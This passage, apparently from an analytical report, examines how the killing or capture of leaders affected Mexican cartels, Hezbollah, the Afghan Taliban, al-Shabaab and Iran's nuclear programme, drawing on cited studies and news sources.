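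The delayed rise in homicides among the general population fits this last explanation, since discipline would take time to break down. But the evidence is indirect. The study has no data on kidnapping or extortion, and its general population, everyone except men aged 15 to 39, includes older traffickers as well as bystanders.

Removing a subordinate can help a cartel's leader restore discipline, as happened in Tijuana. A faction under Teodoro García Simental favoured kidnapping, while a rival faction under Luis Fernando Sánchez Arellano preferred to concentrate on drugs. After police arrested García Simental in January 2010, Sánchez Arellano regained control of the cartel and restrained its members from kidnapping.

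Phillips (2015), in *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, used his own data on Mexican criminal groups and found that violence fell at first but rose later, as cartels broke up and new groups emerged to supply the market. The early fall occurred only when mid-level leaders were arrested, not killed. So neither his study nor that of Calderón and colleagues found that removing a boss reduced violence early on. The two studies differ more about later violence, but Calderón and colleagues could follow only 8 of their 18 cases for more than a year, so they may have missed the increase that Phillips found.

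International Crisis Group counted 76 armed criminal groups in Mexico in 2010 and 205 in 2020. It relied largely on blogs that report on the drug war, so some of the growth may reflect better coverage. The loss of bosses is only one reason groups multiply. The Mexico Violence Resource Project summarizes research suggesting that, beyond some point, further fragmentation may not increase violence.

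### Sinaloa after Zambada

Ismael "El Mayo" Zambada and Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán led the Sinaloa cartel together for many years. Mexico extradited Guzmán to the United States in 2017. His sons, known as Los Chapitos, defeated a former associate who challenged them, and the cartel held together with Zambada still in place.

On 25 July 2024 US agents arrested Zambada at an airfield near El Paso. He said that one of Guzmán's sons, Joaquín Guzmán López, had lured him to a meeting, kidnapped him and put him on a plane. Guzmán López admitted the abduction when he pleaded guilty to drug charges in December 2025.

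Fighting between Los Chapitos and Zambada's faction, Los Mayos, broke out on 9 September 2024. ACLED, which compiles conflict records from the press and other open sources, recorded at least 116 violent events involving armed groups in Sinaloa state in the third quarter of 2024, double the previous quarter's total, and 330 in the fourth. The war spread to Durango and Baja California Sur, and allies of the two factions fought over smuggling routes near the US border.

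Local press counted close to 2,000 homicides in Sinaloa in the first year of the war, and a similar number of people missing. These counts include murders unrelated to the cartel but exclude killings in other states and missing people who are dead. The war continued through a second year, so the toll by October 2026 was well above 2,000.

Violence in Sinaloa was 29 per cent lower in the first eight months of 2026 than a year earlier. Mexico had more than 13,000 federal personnel in the state by May, but Los Mayos had also taken much of Los Chapitos' territory in Culiacán, the state capital. Meanwhile, violence doubled in the port of Mazatlán.

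### Jalisco after El Mencho

The Jalisco cartel, known by its Spanish initials CJNG, exists partly because of an earlier arrest. HSToday's *The Killing of El Mencho* traces it to the break-up of the Milenio cartel after the arrest of its leader, Óscar Orlando Nava Valencia. Oseguera and two associates formed a faction that gradually took control of Jalisco. A study that tracks homicides for only a year after an arrest would miss the damage such a faction does over the next fifteen years.

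On 22 February 2026 Mexican forces, using US intelligence, raided a ranch in Tapalpa, Jalisco, and fatally wounded Oseguera. His men blocked roads and burned vehicles and shops. The University of Michigan's *Why the fall of Mexico’s most wanted kingpin matters* cites reports of more than 200 incidents across roughly 20 of Mexico's 32 states. According to the Wilson Center's *The Killing of “El Mencho”*, most incidents ended within hours, and Stratfor's *Mexico* (2026) reported a substantial decline by 27 February. The violence looks like retaliation meant to signal strength. According to the University of Michigan analysis, such a display can also deter members from defecting while the leadership is uncertain.

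Many analysts expected worse. Janes, a defence intelligence company, had "high confidence" that Oseguera's death would significantly affect violence, citing the violence that followed the arrests of Guzmán's son Ovidio in 2019 and 2023. Those episodes are better evidence that cartels retaliate than that they split. RUSI's *The Limits of Decapitation* said ordinary Mexicans were certain to suffer as violence escalated. The security expert David Saucedo told Lister and Correa, in *Will the killing of ‘El Mencho’ set off turf wars*, that four commanders might fight over the succession, though he thought a negotiated transition was also possible. Lister and Correa added that Oseguera's son was in a US prison and two of Oseguera's brothers were in Mexican jails. Other experts thought from the start that a decentralized cartel run like a franchise could survive without him, as Artiles Garcia (2026)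 reported in *Mexican Jalisco cartel may survive El Mencho's demise, experts warn*.

The feared war had not broken out by October. The navy arrested Audias Flores, a regional commander and possible successor, on 27 April. According to Infobae's *Captura del “Jardinero” golpeó al CJNG pero no debilitó su estructura* (2026), ACLED's Sandra Pellegrini said in a May webinar that there was no evidence of internal fractures or of rivals taking advantage. Authorities arrested another commander, Ramón Álvarez, in July. Neither arrest set off a visible struggle for power.

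It is less clear who is in charge. The US National Counterterrorism Center has listed Oseguera's stepson, Juan Carlos Valencia González ("El 03" or "R3"), as the cartel's top leader since June, and the United States offers up to $25 million for him, according to Vanguardia's *Descartan en EU fractura de CJNG, tras muerte de ‘El Mencho’*. *A seis meses de la muerte de “El Mencho”* (Sanchez, 2026) describes him as having absolute command of 15,000 to 20,000 members.

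InSight Crime, which researches organized crime in Latin America, was more doubtful. In *The Insight Take*, Bonello, Dittmar and colleagues (2026) called the succession messy. They noted that Valencia González was one of several senior figures with a claim to power and thought the cartel might avoid naming a single visible boss. Saucedo had also said in February that Valencia González, the stepson, lacked influence among the other commanders. Washington may have chosen one man partly because it needs someone to charge and pursue.

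The fullest assessment comes from the Overseas Security Advisory Council (OSAC), through which the State Department works with private companies. Seven months after Oseguera's death, its analysts found no large-scale fragmentation and no significant violent struggle for the leadership. They also thought the cartel had weakened somewhat structurally, because it had launched no large-scale attacks or territorial offensives since February. According to Infobae's *Sin fragmentarse pero con un debilitamiento estructural* (2026), drone attacks in Michoacán continued, as did the cartel's support for Los Chapitos. That support outlasted Oseguera, whom Mexico's security minister, Omar García Harfuch, had called the direct link between the two groups.

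Harfuch described the cartel somewhat differently. *¿Qué pasó con el CJNG tras la muerte de ‘El Mencho’?* (Alcántara Contreras, 2026) reports that in June he acknowledged that it was dividing into regional factions, though without a general rise in violence. If those factions no longer obey Valencia González or anyone else, the cartel has already splintered, but peacefully. Outsiders could easily mistake that for unity, because commanders who keep the same name and don't fight each other look much like commanders who follow orders.

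Official homicide figures also fell in the first eight months of 2026, by 39.6 per cent from a year earlier in Jalisco and 40.5 per cent in Michoacán, according to UA.News' *OSAC sees no large-scale CJNG breakup after El Mencho’s death*. Oseguera's death probably does not explain most of the drop, since ACLED's count of violence in Jalisco had already fallen by 21 per cent in 2025 and violence was falling in much of the country. The cartel may also be hiding more of its killings. Forced disappearances are a severe problem in Jalisco, and a murder without a body does not appear in the homicide figures.

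### Why one cartel split and the other did not

The most obvious difference between the two cases is who removed the leader. A son of El Chapo handed Zambada to the Americans, so Zambada's men had an enemy inside the cartel to punish. Soldiers killed Oseguera, and his men attacked roads and shops instead of each other. If one of his commanders had visibly betrayed him, his men might have fought each other too.

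The cartels also divided power differently. In Sinaloa, two factions had armed men in the same city, and Zambada's presence had helped to keep them together. Harfuch told reporters that the Jalisco cartel's regional leaders had clearly marked territories and that this had helped to prevent runaway violence, according to Corona's *SSPC detecta vínculo de "El Mencho" con facción "Los Chapitos* (2026). Five months before Oseguera was killed, ODNI's *New Generation Jalisco Cartel (CJNG)* (2025) reported that regional leaders already managed daily operations for him and that smaller cartels joined through franchise agreements.

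Oseguera may also have prepared his cartel to manage without him. OSAC's analysts suggest that the constant threat of arrest had already pushed him out of daily operations, and that members may have come to value the cartel's brand more than loyalty to him. Around 2022, however, Los Mezcales, a faction in Colima state, left the cartel because they believed he had died, and weeks of violence followed. Loyalty to him evidently mattered to some members then, although he may have delegated more over the next four years.

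Other explanations fit Jalisco but don't distinguish it from Sinaloa. Victoria Dittmar of InSight Crime argued at the webinar that high profits gave the cartel's cells a reason to keep cooperating. Chris Dalby, a security consultant, thought government pressure had helped prevent an immediate split. But the Sinaloa cartel was also rich, and a large deployment of soldiers to its home state did not end its war. Lister and Correa attributed that war to the lack of a clear family successor and suggested that Jalisco had the same problem. But both Sinaloa factions had heirs, Guzmán's sons on one side and Zambada's son on the other, which may have made compromise harder.

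The timing also favoured the Jalisco cartel. It was strong enough when Zambada fell to back Los Chapitos and prolong the fighting. When Oseguera fell, the cartel's main rival was still divided by internal fighting and poorly placed to take advantage. The cartel faced little competition in Jalisco, so it could reduce its visible violence there without losing territory.

That advantage may not last if Los Mayos win in Sinaloa. UA.News mentions reports of renewed fighting between Los Mayos and the Jalisco cartel. Dalby expected any changes inside the Jalisco cartel to appear first among its local franchises, whose members have the weakest ties to Oseguera's family and could change sides even without a fight over the leadership.

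## Groups that held together: Hezbollah, the Afghan Taliban and al-Shabaab

Hezbollah, the Afghan Taliban and Somalia's al-Shabaab each lost a leader to an airstrike and went on fighting under a single command. In all three, a small council picked the next leader from the old leader's circle, usually within days. But a council does not guarantee unity. The GIA's council endorsed a successor in 1994 and rivals overthrew him within weeks, and the Pakistani Taliban lost much of its Mehsud wing after its council chose Fazlullah. The three groups that held together also had ways to uphold the council's choice. Hezbollah had Iran's backing, the Afghan Taliban had a refuge in Pakistan, and al-Shabaab had a security service that hunted down defectors.

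| Group | Leader lost | Successor | Time until the group named him | His earlier post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah | Abbas al-Musawi, February 1992 | Hassan Nasrallah | Days | Council member |
| Hezbollah | Hassan Nasrallah, September 2024 | Naim Qassem | A month | Deputy leader |
| Afghan Taliban | Mullah Omar, April 2013 | Akhtar Mansour | Over two years, while the group hid the death | Deputy leader |
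| Afghan Taliban | Akhtar Mansour, May 2016 | Haibatullah Akhundzada | Four days | Deputy leader |
| Al-Shabaab | Ahmed Godane, September 2014 | Ahmed Diriye | Five days | Aide to Godane |

### Hezbollah after Musawi

Iran's Revolutionary Guards founded Hezbollah in 1982 to fight the Israeli forces that had invaded Lebanon. It is both a Shia militia and a political party, and its Shura Council of about seven men elects the secretary-general. On 16 February 1992 Israeli helicopters fired on a convoy in southern Lebanon and killed Musawi, who had led the group for less than a year, along with his wife, his son and four other people. Within days the council elected Nasrallah, a 31-year-old cleric. It passed over Musawi's deputy, Naim Qassem, who kept that post for the next three decades.

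Hezbollah fired rockets into northern Israel almost immediately after Abbas al-Musawi was killed in February 1992. On 7 March a car bomb in Ankara killed Ehud Sadan, the Israeli embassy's security chief. The encyclopedia entry *Assassination of Abbas al-Musawi* lists this bombing among the responses to al-Musawi's killing. On 17 March a truck bomb destroyed the Israeli embassy in Buenos Aires. *Abbas al Musawi February 16th 1992* (2021), from the Alma Center, an Israeli research organization, puts the dead at 29 and describes the attack as revenge.

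The bombing's timing and a claim in the name of Islamic Jihad suggest retaliation for Musawi's death, but a month is a short time to plan a truck bombing on another continent. According to Stanford's CISAC, Islamic Jihad was another name for Hezbollah's external branch, which had hijacked an American airliner in 1985, so the network for such an attack existed before either Musawi or Nasrallah led the group. In 2024 Argentina's highest criminal court blamed Iran for the bombing and for another in 1994, which killed 85 people at a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires. The court thought Iran was punishing Argentina for cancelling nuclear contracts. If so, Musawi's death may have prompted an attack that Iran already wanted.

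The National Interest's *Hezbollah's Turning Point Came in 1992* (2022) argues that the group took its modern form only when Nasrallah took over. It became much more capable under him, and in 2000 Israel withdrew from southern Lebanon under pressure from its attacks. It is harder to show that he was more radical than Musawi. In the summer of 1992 he took Hezbollah into a Lebanese parliamentary election for the first time, and it won eight seats. In 1996 he accepted an American-brokered understanding with Israel that neither side would attack civilians, though both broke it at times. The only open split of those years came from the more radical side. Subhi al-Tufayli, Hezbollah's first secretary-general, objected to Nasrallah's course and led a revolt in 1997. The group expelled him, and few members followed him out.

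Nasrallah's talent explains only part of Hezbollah's growth. Lebanon's civil war had ended in 1990, and Syria, which then dominated the country, let Hezbollah keep its weapons when other militias had to give theirs up. Iran continued to fund the group. Freeman cites Hezbollah as a bureaucratized group, with a council and separate divisions for fighting, social programmes and politics, and notes that killing Musawi did not hinder its ability to attack Israel.

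Freeman also allows for "resurgent" leaders, who make a mature organization depend on one person again. Nasrallah seems to have been one. Over 32 years his office became the link between the politicians, the fighters and Iran. By 2024 Hezbollah's leader was much harder to replace than Musawi had been when Israel killed him.

### Hezbollah after Nasrallah

Hezbollah began firing at Israel on 8 October 2023, a day after the Hamas attack. Over the next year Israel killed Hezbollah's field commanders one after another. According to Naharnet's *Israeli report* (2026), which relays the Jerusalem Post and the Saudi newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, Hezbollah kept its units ignorant of each other to guard against spies, so a dead commander's replacement did not always learn where the weapons were or whom to contact. A Shia cleric claimed that Israeli drone operators sometimes knew more about a unit than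 its new commander did. Some surviving commanders urged Nasrallah to launch an all-out war, but he refused.

Israel then killed most of the command within days. USIP's *Nasrallah Assassination* lists the deaths of the head of the missile unit on 25 September 2024, the head of the drone unit on 26 September, and Nasrallah on 27 September, along with the commander of the southern front and a general of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A deputy head of Hezbollah's Central Council died the next day. On 3 October Israel killed Hashem Safieddine, Nasrallah's cousin and expected successor, before the council could confirm him. Hezbollah still had an obvious next in line in Qassem, whom the council chose at the end of the month, as Israel National News' *Hezbollah still has not fully replaced Nasrallah* (2026) recounts.

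Qassem accepted a truce on 27 November 2024. About 100 officers of Iran's Revolutionary Guards arrived soon afterwards, according to a Reuters investigation carried in Ynet's *How Iran's IRGC rebooted Hezbollah to be ready for war*. They reportedly filled vacant posts, retrained fighters and replaced the hierarchy with small units that knew little about each other. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, two of whom knew the Guards' work at first hand. Lebanon24's *A New Generation Without Names* (2026) cites a Lebanese security source who told Erem News that Hezbollah had promoted dozens of new commanders on whom Lebanon's security services had incomplete files. The military analyst Mohammad Youssef al-Nour thought Hezbollah could fill the vacancies but not replace decades of experience.

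On 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Hezbollah fired rockets at Israel in support of Tehran. The Israeli offensive that followed killed more than 1,000 people in Lebanon within weeks. Nasrallah had refused a full war in 2024, but the rocket fire does not necessarily show that his successor was more reckless, because Hezbollah faced a different choice by 2026. Iran, its patron, was under attack, and Israeli strikes had killed about 500 people in Lebanon during the truce.

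Qassem may not have had much say in the decision. An unnamed Lebanese security source quoted by Lebanon24 in October said that Hezbollah's politicians opposed joining another war, while its commanders were waiting to hear what the Revolutionary Guards wanted. The source said the reorganization gave the Guards a direct line to Hezbollah's military council and left the politicians with less influence than they had under Nasrallah. This is one person's account in an unfriendly outlet, but it fits the Reuters report that the Guards took direct supervision of the military wing. If it is true, Qassem lost control to the group's patron rather than to its lowest-ranking fighters.

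Kassem Kassir, a commentator close to Hezbollah, told Asharq Al-Awsat that the group had reorganized its ranks and kept its cohesion under Qassem, according to Israel National News' Hebrew edition. Mona Fayad, a Lebanese academic who opposes Hezbollah, replied that it can no longer mobilize its supporters as well and that Iran now makes more of its decisions. Both say the leadership has become more collective. Israeli officials estimate that the wars put between a third and a half of Hezbollah's operational manpower out of action, but outsiders cannot check this.

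By November 2026 Hezbollah was weaker and more isolated, but it had not split. Lebanon's government had banned its military activities on the day the group entered the war. In June the US and Iran reached an understanding to end the war, and Lebanon signed a framework agreement with Israel that includes Hezbollah's disarmament. Qassem rejects that agreement. Infobae's *El líder del grupo terrorista Hezbollah aseguró estar dispuesto a negociar armamento* (2026) reports that in a speech on 11 November he offered to discuss the weapons only after Israel withdraws, and said Israel had left just three of more than 60 occupied localities. Libnanews' *Kassem* notes that the 2024 truce treats disarmament and withdrawal as parts of one process, so the condition that Israel withdraw first is his own. Nobody has announced a breakaway faction, and Qassem still speaks for the whole group.

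### Four killings in Afghanistan

The Afghan Taliban lost far more field commanders than Hezbollah did, over a much longer war. *Targeted Killings in Afghanistan* (Wilner, 2010) examines four of them, three killed between May and July 2007 and one in February 2008. The most senior was Mullah Dadullah, the Taliban's top commander inside Afghanistan. In March 2007 the Afghan government freed his brother Mansoor in exchange for a kidnapped Italian journalist. American forces secretly tracked Mansoor to Dadullah, and British commandos killed Dadullah in Helmand province that May.

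Wilner used press reports, official documents and the daily bulletins of private security firms to compile every recorded act of Taliban violence in the two or three weeks before and after each death. The table shows combined totals for the four cases. Hard targets are soldiers, police and armed guards, and soft targets are officials, aid workers and civilians.

| | Before the killings | After the killings |
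|---|---|---|
| Small-arms and rocket attacks | 180 | 207 |
| Roadside and other improvised bombs | 109 | 116 |
| Of these, failed | 21 (19%) | 39 (34%) |
| Suicide bombings | 43 | 29 |
| Of these, failed | 18 (42%) | 14 (48%) |
| Suicide bombings with a known hard target | 24 | 13 |
| Suicide bombings with a known soft target | 6 | 6 |

Total Taliban attacks rose by about 6 per cent after the killings. Suicide bombings, which take the most skill and planning, fell by a third, while small-arms fire, which takes the least, increased. Bombs also failed more often. Wilner concludes that the killings made the Taliban less professional for a while and pushed them towards easier targets. Rigterink found only weak signs of such lost capacity in Pakistan, but she measured in months and could easily have missed a dip that lasted a few weeks.

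The share of Taliban suicide bombings aimed at soft targets rose after the deaths only because attacks on hard targets fell. There were six soft-target bombings before the deaths and six afterwards. The rise in the share also came entirely from the Dadullah case, where soft-target bombings rose from two to six. In the other three cases combined, they fell from four to none. Soft targets are also not always bystanders. After Dadullah died, small-arms attacks on the Afghan police, the weakest of the uniformed forces, rose from 10 to 31, while those on civilians fell from six to two.

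Wilner uses the weeks before each killing to estimate what would have happened without it. That comparison is doubtful in May and June, because fighting in Afghanistan picks up every spring. Some attacks may also be counted twice, as "after" one death and "before" the next, because the second commander died four weeks after Dadullah. With four cases and no comparison group, the study is more useful for identifying what kind of change to look for than for measuring it.

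Wilner's evidence on the Taliban leadership's reaction may be more useful. Mullah Omar, the movement's founder, issued new rules a month after Dadullah's death. Members of the central command were to stay out of southern Afghanistan, and district commanders were to plan their own operations and report them through the Taliban's shadow governors. The Taliban were to discourage personality cults, since a hero's death demoralizes his followers. Four spokesmen would share one name, so that an arrest would reveal little. Wilner takes these rules as signs of fear and lost morale, which they may have been, but they also made the movement depend less on any one commander.

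Omar replaced Dadullah with Dadullah's freed brother, Mansoor, but then dismissed him for disobedience. Pakistani forces captured Mansoor in February 2008. Wilner thinks the Taliban were short of good candidates. But Omar could dismiss a popular commander's brother without a mutiny, which the Pakistani Taliban's leaders probably could not have done.

### Younger and harder commanders

American raids on mid-level commanders multiplied in 2010 and 2011. Alex Strick van Linschoten and Felix Kuehn, two researchers who had lived in Kandahar, warned in 2011 that the raids were replacing men who had known Omar's government of the 1990s with younger ones. The younger men had grown up in the war, had weaker ties to the old leadership and were more open to al-Qaeda's ideas. NATO officers also reported that the commanders they faced were getting younger. The worry that removals bring in worse men is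 most plausible here, because it concerns hundreds of replacements instead of one.

The evidence consists mostly of interviews and officers' impressions. Commanders also get younger in any long war, as older men die, tire or are promoted. A July 2009 CIA review, which WikiLeaks later published, judged that the Taliban's succession planning and supply of capable middle-ranking men limited the damage from the killing of its leaders.

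Later events are a better test of whether the leadership had lost control of the younger commanders. They may have been more radical than the men they replaced, but they still obeyed orders to stop fighting. In June 2018 the Taliban declared a three-day truce for the Eid holiday. Fighters walked into government-held cities, posed for photographs with soldiers, and went back to war when the truce ended. The Taliban's February 2020 agreement with the United States was a harder test, because units across the country had to stop attacking American troops while they kept attacking Afghan ones. No American died in combat from then until August 2021, when an Islamic State bomber struck Kabul airport.

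### Mansour and Haibatullah

The Taliban's worst succession crisis followed the natural death of Mullah Omar in April 2013. His deputy, Akhtar Mansour, ran the movement and issued statements in Omar's name for over two years. Afghan intelligence revealed the death in July 2015. Within two days, a gathering of senior figures in Pakistan declared Mansour leader, and Omar's son and brother walked out. Opponents complained that too few people had taken part and that Pakistan's intelligence service had arranged the result.

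With help from clerics, Mansour won over Omar's family by September, and he gave family members posts the next spring. He fought those he could not persuade. In November Mullah Muhammad Rasool, a former governor, set up a rival Taliban in the west, with the same Mansoor Dadullah as one of his deputies. Mansour's men killed Mansoor Dadullah within days. Rasool's faction survived in a few districts but never threatened the main movement. Other dissidents joined the Islamic State's Khorasan branch, which the Taliban also fought. The capture of the northern city of Kunduz in September 2015 helped Mansour too. The Taliban held it for only two weeks, but it was the first provincial capital they had taken since 2001.

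An American drone strike killed Mansour in Balochistan, Pakistan, on 21 May 2016. The US government had called him an obstacle to peace talks. Four days later the leadership council chose Haibatullah Akhundzada, a religious judge and one of Mansour's two deputies, to succeed him. The other deputy, Sirajuddin Haqqani, kept his post, and Omar's son Yaqoob became the second deputy. The choice satisfied the main factions because Haibatullah had no army of his own to favour, and the two deputies, who did have followings, got a share of power. Mansour's quarrels the previous year had probably made the succession easier, because the people most likely to object had already left or reconciled with the leadership.

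Abrahms called Haibatullah more extreme than Mansour, and Haibatullah's education policy supports that. After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, he kept girls out of secondary school and women out of universities, against the wishes of some of his own ministers. The difference is harder to find during the war. The Taliban killed more than 60 people with a truck bomb in Kabul a month before Mansour died, and about 100 with an ambulance bomb there in January 2018, under Haibatullah. Haibatullah also made the deal with Washington that Mansour had refused. By then the Americans had agreed to negotiate without the Afghan government and to discuss leaving, so the deal reflected a change in the terms more than in the Taliban.

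### Al-Shabaab after Godane

Al-Shabaab grew out of the Islamist courts that briefly governed much of southern Somalia in 2006, and joined al-Qaeda in 2012. In May 2008 an American strike killed one of its founders, Aden Hashi Ayro. Gilsinan's *Here's What Often Happens After You Kill a Terrorist Leader* quotes Kenneth Menkhaus, a political scientist who studies the group, as saying that "Godane stepped in and it was business as usual."

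By 2013 several of al-Shabaab's founders were openly accusing its leader, Ahmed Godane, of tyranny and of killing Muslims needlessly. That June his men killed two of them, including Ibrahim al-Afghani, once his close friend. Hassan Dahir Aweys, an elder of the movement, fled and ended up in government custody. Another founder, Mukhtar Robow, withdrew to his clan's territory with his own fighters. In September Godane's men shot dead Omar Hammami, an American member who had criticized him online. The same month, al-Shabaab gunmen killed almost 70 people at the Westgate shopping mall in Nairobi.

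Godane's purge did not break up al-Shabaab the way Zitouni's had broken up the GIA, perhaps because it was limited to a few prominent men. Godane also relied on the Amniyat, a security service that answered to him and operated separately from the regional commanders. Those commanders were less able to leave with their men than Algerian unit leaders had been, and most stayed.

An American airstrike killed Godane on 1 September 2014. Five days later al-Shabaab confirmed his death, named Ahmed Diriye (also known as Abu Ubaidah) as leader, and renewed its allegiance to al-Qaeda. Nobody of comparable rank remained to contest the choice. Menkhaus thought the government's offer of amnesty might persuade fighters who disliked the group's direction to leave. A former intelligence chief did surrender that December, and Robow defected to the government in 2017 and later became a minister. Neither started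 a rival group or brought a large part of al-Shabaab with him.

Audrey Kurth Cronin, who studies how terrorist campaigns end, told Gilsinan that al-Shabaab was unlikely to die with its leader because it was a fractious jumble of clans and competing individuals, too loosely organized for one death to matter. The group did survive, though perhaps for a different reason. Menkhaus called Godane the clear driver of its strategy, mainly because of the purge, and since 2014 al-Shabaab has looked more like a centralized organization that passed intact to its next leader.

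### Defections and attacks under Diriye

The Islamic State tried hard to win al-Shabaab over in 2015, when its caliphate was at its height, but Diriye refused. Abdulqadir Mumin, a cleric in the northern mountains, swore allegiance to Baghdadi that October with perhaps 20 followers. He lasted because he was far from al-Shabaab's main forces. In the south, the Amniyat arrested or killed members, including commanders, who tried to do the same. A year earlier, six commanders of the Pakistani Taliban had sworn allegiance to the Islamic State unharmed, because nobody above them could punish them.

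Al-Shabaab's attacks did not ease after Godane's death. Gunmen killed 148 people, nearly all students, at a university in Garissa, Kenya, in April 2015. The following January, fighters overran a Kenyan army base in Somalia and killed well over 100 soldiers. On 14 October 2017, a truck bomb at a Mogadishu junction killed nearly 600 people, the deadliest attack in the country's history. Godane's death probably did not free the group from restraint, since he had approved the Westgate attack and crushed the colleagues who objected to killing civilians.

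Al-Shabaab never claimed the 2017 bombing, but its leaders probably still controlled the group. Somalia's intelligence agency says that Bashir Ahmed Haaji Nuunow, who ran the group's secret service from 2016 to 2024, helped plan it, according to Infobae's *Somalia mata a un antiguo jefe del servicio secreto del grupo yihadista* (2026). The agency has reason to exaggerate the guilt of a man it killed, but a bomb of that size required an organization. When another truck bomb killed more than 80 people in December 2019, the group claimed the attack and apologized to the Muslim victims. Its leaders seem to have ordered such attacks and then worried about the public's reaction.

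Somalia's government, helped by clan militias, retook much of the centre of the country from August 2022, but al-Shabaab recaptured several towns there in 2025. It still held rural areas of central and southern Somalia in late 2026. Garowe Online's *Somalia says strike kills founding Al-Shabaab leader* (2026) reported the death of a founding member in July. According to Africa Confidential's *Al Shabaab tests Hassan Sheikh’s resolve as troop drawdown nears* (2026), the intelligence agency said in August that it had killed a veteran commander, Abdullahi Ganey, a day after al-Shabaab claimed to have killed at least 20 soldiers with a roadside bomb.

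AllAfrica's *Somalia* reports, citing the intelligence agency, that Faysal Yusuf Macallin Abdulle ran al-Shabaab's finances in the Mogadishu region from 2007 to 2011, became chief accountant, and headed the finance department from 2014 to 2024. He handed over to Abdullahi Hassan Abdi Cosoble, whom Somali forces killed in January 2026, and died in an operation that October. Nobody has independently verified these details. If they are right, Abdulle held senior posts under both Godane and Diriye and gave up the top finance job while still alive, which suggests that al-Shabaab replaces officials routinely as well as after airstrikes.

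## Iran's nuclear programme after the killing of its scientists and leaders

Iran's nuclear programme belongs to a state, so a death cannot split it the way losing a commander can split a militant group. But it is the closest parallel to an AI project, because it is a technical project in which restraint depended partly on particular people. Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader from 1989, had the final say over the programme and had declared nuclear weapons forbidden by Islam. A fairly small group of scientists knew how to go about building one. Israel killed many of them in June 2025, and American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei in February 2026. The scientists' deaths probably lengthened the time Iran would need to make a bomb. It is harder to say whether Khamenei's death made Iran more likely to try, because his successor had not appeared in public by August 2026 and may not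 be making the decisions.

### The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

Fakhrizadeh had run the Amad Plan, a secret effort to design nuclear weapons that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, believes Iran ended in 2003. On 27 November 2020 a remote-controlled machine gun killed him on a road near Tehran. Iran blamed Israel, and unnamed American officials confirmed Israel's role to The New York Times, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law*. Israel maintained that parts of the weapons project had continued under him. A 2020 US government report said he led military research that could be useful for a weapon, but concluded that Iran was not then doing the key work on one. He was important for his knowledge and the people he managed, and there is no sign that he was restraining anyone.

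Four days after his death, Iran's parliament passed a law to expand the programme. It required the government to produce at least 120 kilograms a year of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, and to end the more intrusive inspections unless other countries lifted sanctions on oil and banking within two months. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons usually need about 90 per cent, but most of the work of reaching that level is done by the time uranium is enriched to 20 per cent.

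The law was in preparation before the killing, though its timing makes it look like revenge. Parliament's research centre, cited by the Washington Institute, traces the bill to June 2020. Radio Farda's *Majlis to Oblige Government to Enrich Uranium up to 20%* reports that members approved a draft on 2 November, more than three weeks before the killing. The draft already included the 120-kilogram requirement and the limits on inspections. It gave the government two months to begin enriching, whereas the final law, as translated in USIP's *New Iran Law Accelerating Enrichment*, required it to begin immediately. The killing may explain the change, and both the Washington Institute and the Arms Control Association think it sped up the bill's passage.

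| Date | Event | Highest level of enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2018 | The US announces its withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal | 3.67%, the deal's limit |
| 8 July 2019 | The IAEA verifies Iran's first breach of that limit | Up to 5% |
| 2 November 2020 | Parliament approves the draft law | Up to 5% |
| 27 November 2020 | Fakhrizadeh is killed | Up to 5% |
| 4 January 2021 | Iran starts enriching to 20% at Fordow, an underground plant | 20% |
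| 11 April 2021 | An explosion damages the Natanz enrichment plant | 20% |
| 17 April 2021 | The IAEA verifies production of uranium enriched up to 60% | 60% |

The enrichment dates come from the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) and a shorter IAEA report that April. Iran first breached the deal after the American withdrawal, 16 months before Fakhrizadeh died. By November 2020 it had about 12 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed, although production had slowed that autumn.

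Iran raised enrichment to 20 per cent to comply with the law, as it told the IAEA on 31 December. In an explanatory note, published as the IAEA's *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), Iran called the US withdrawal the root cause and listed Fakhrizadeh's killing and sabotage at Natanz as further grievances. Iran had an interest in blaming Washington, but the order of events supports its account.

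Iran announced the step to 60 per cent two days after the second explosion at Natanz, in response to the blast, which it also blamed on Israel. Officials justified the step by citing a vague clause in the law about meeting the country's needs for uranium enriched above 20 per cent. If Fakhrizadeh's death had any effect on enrichment, it probably brought the 20 per cent step forward by some weeks.

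The law may have mattered more for diplomacy. President Hassan Rouhani, who had opposed the law, later blamed it for preventing an agreement to lift sanctions in March 2021, according to EA WorldView. But he was defending his own record, and his government had got around parts of the law when it suited him. In February 2021, for example, it reached a temporary understanding with the IAEA that kept some monitoring in place.

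Khamenei was more cautious than many in parliament and ignored hardliners' demands to retaliate for the killing. Mehdi Khalaji's *Iran's New Nuclear Law*, published by the Washington Institute, suggests that Khamenei did not want to spoil the chance of talks with President-elect Joe Biden.

### Khamenei's ruling against nuclear weapons

In August 2005 Iran told the IAEA that Khamenei had issued a fatwa, a religious ruling, against producing, stockpiling or using nuclear weapons. In 2010 he wrote to a disarmament conference in Tehran that using weapons of mass destruction was forbidden. Iranian diplomats offered the ruling as a guarantee in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal.

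Observers disagree about how much Khamenei's fatwa against nuclear weapons bound Iran. Sceptics point out that nobody has produced a formal text from the time of the original ruling, and that some of his later statements condemned only the use of the weapons. A Shia jurist can also revise a fatwa when circumstances change. Iran's first supreme leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, held in 1988 that the interests of the Islamic state could override even basic religious duties. Those who took Khamenei's fatwa seriously replied that he had repeated it in public for years and would have faced consequences for dropping it.

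The Amad Plan ran while Khamenei was supreme leader, which weighs against the view that the ban was purely a matter of faith. Iran halted the plan after inspectors had begun examining its secret plants and the United States had invaded Iraq. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* quotes minutes from August and September 2003, taken from an archive that Israeli agents stole in Tehran. In the minutes, the project's managers divide the work into overt and covert parts, and one manager, Mohammad Mahdi Tehranchi, insists that the number of staff will not fall. This looks like an order to preserve the ability to build a weapon without building one.

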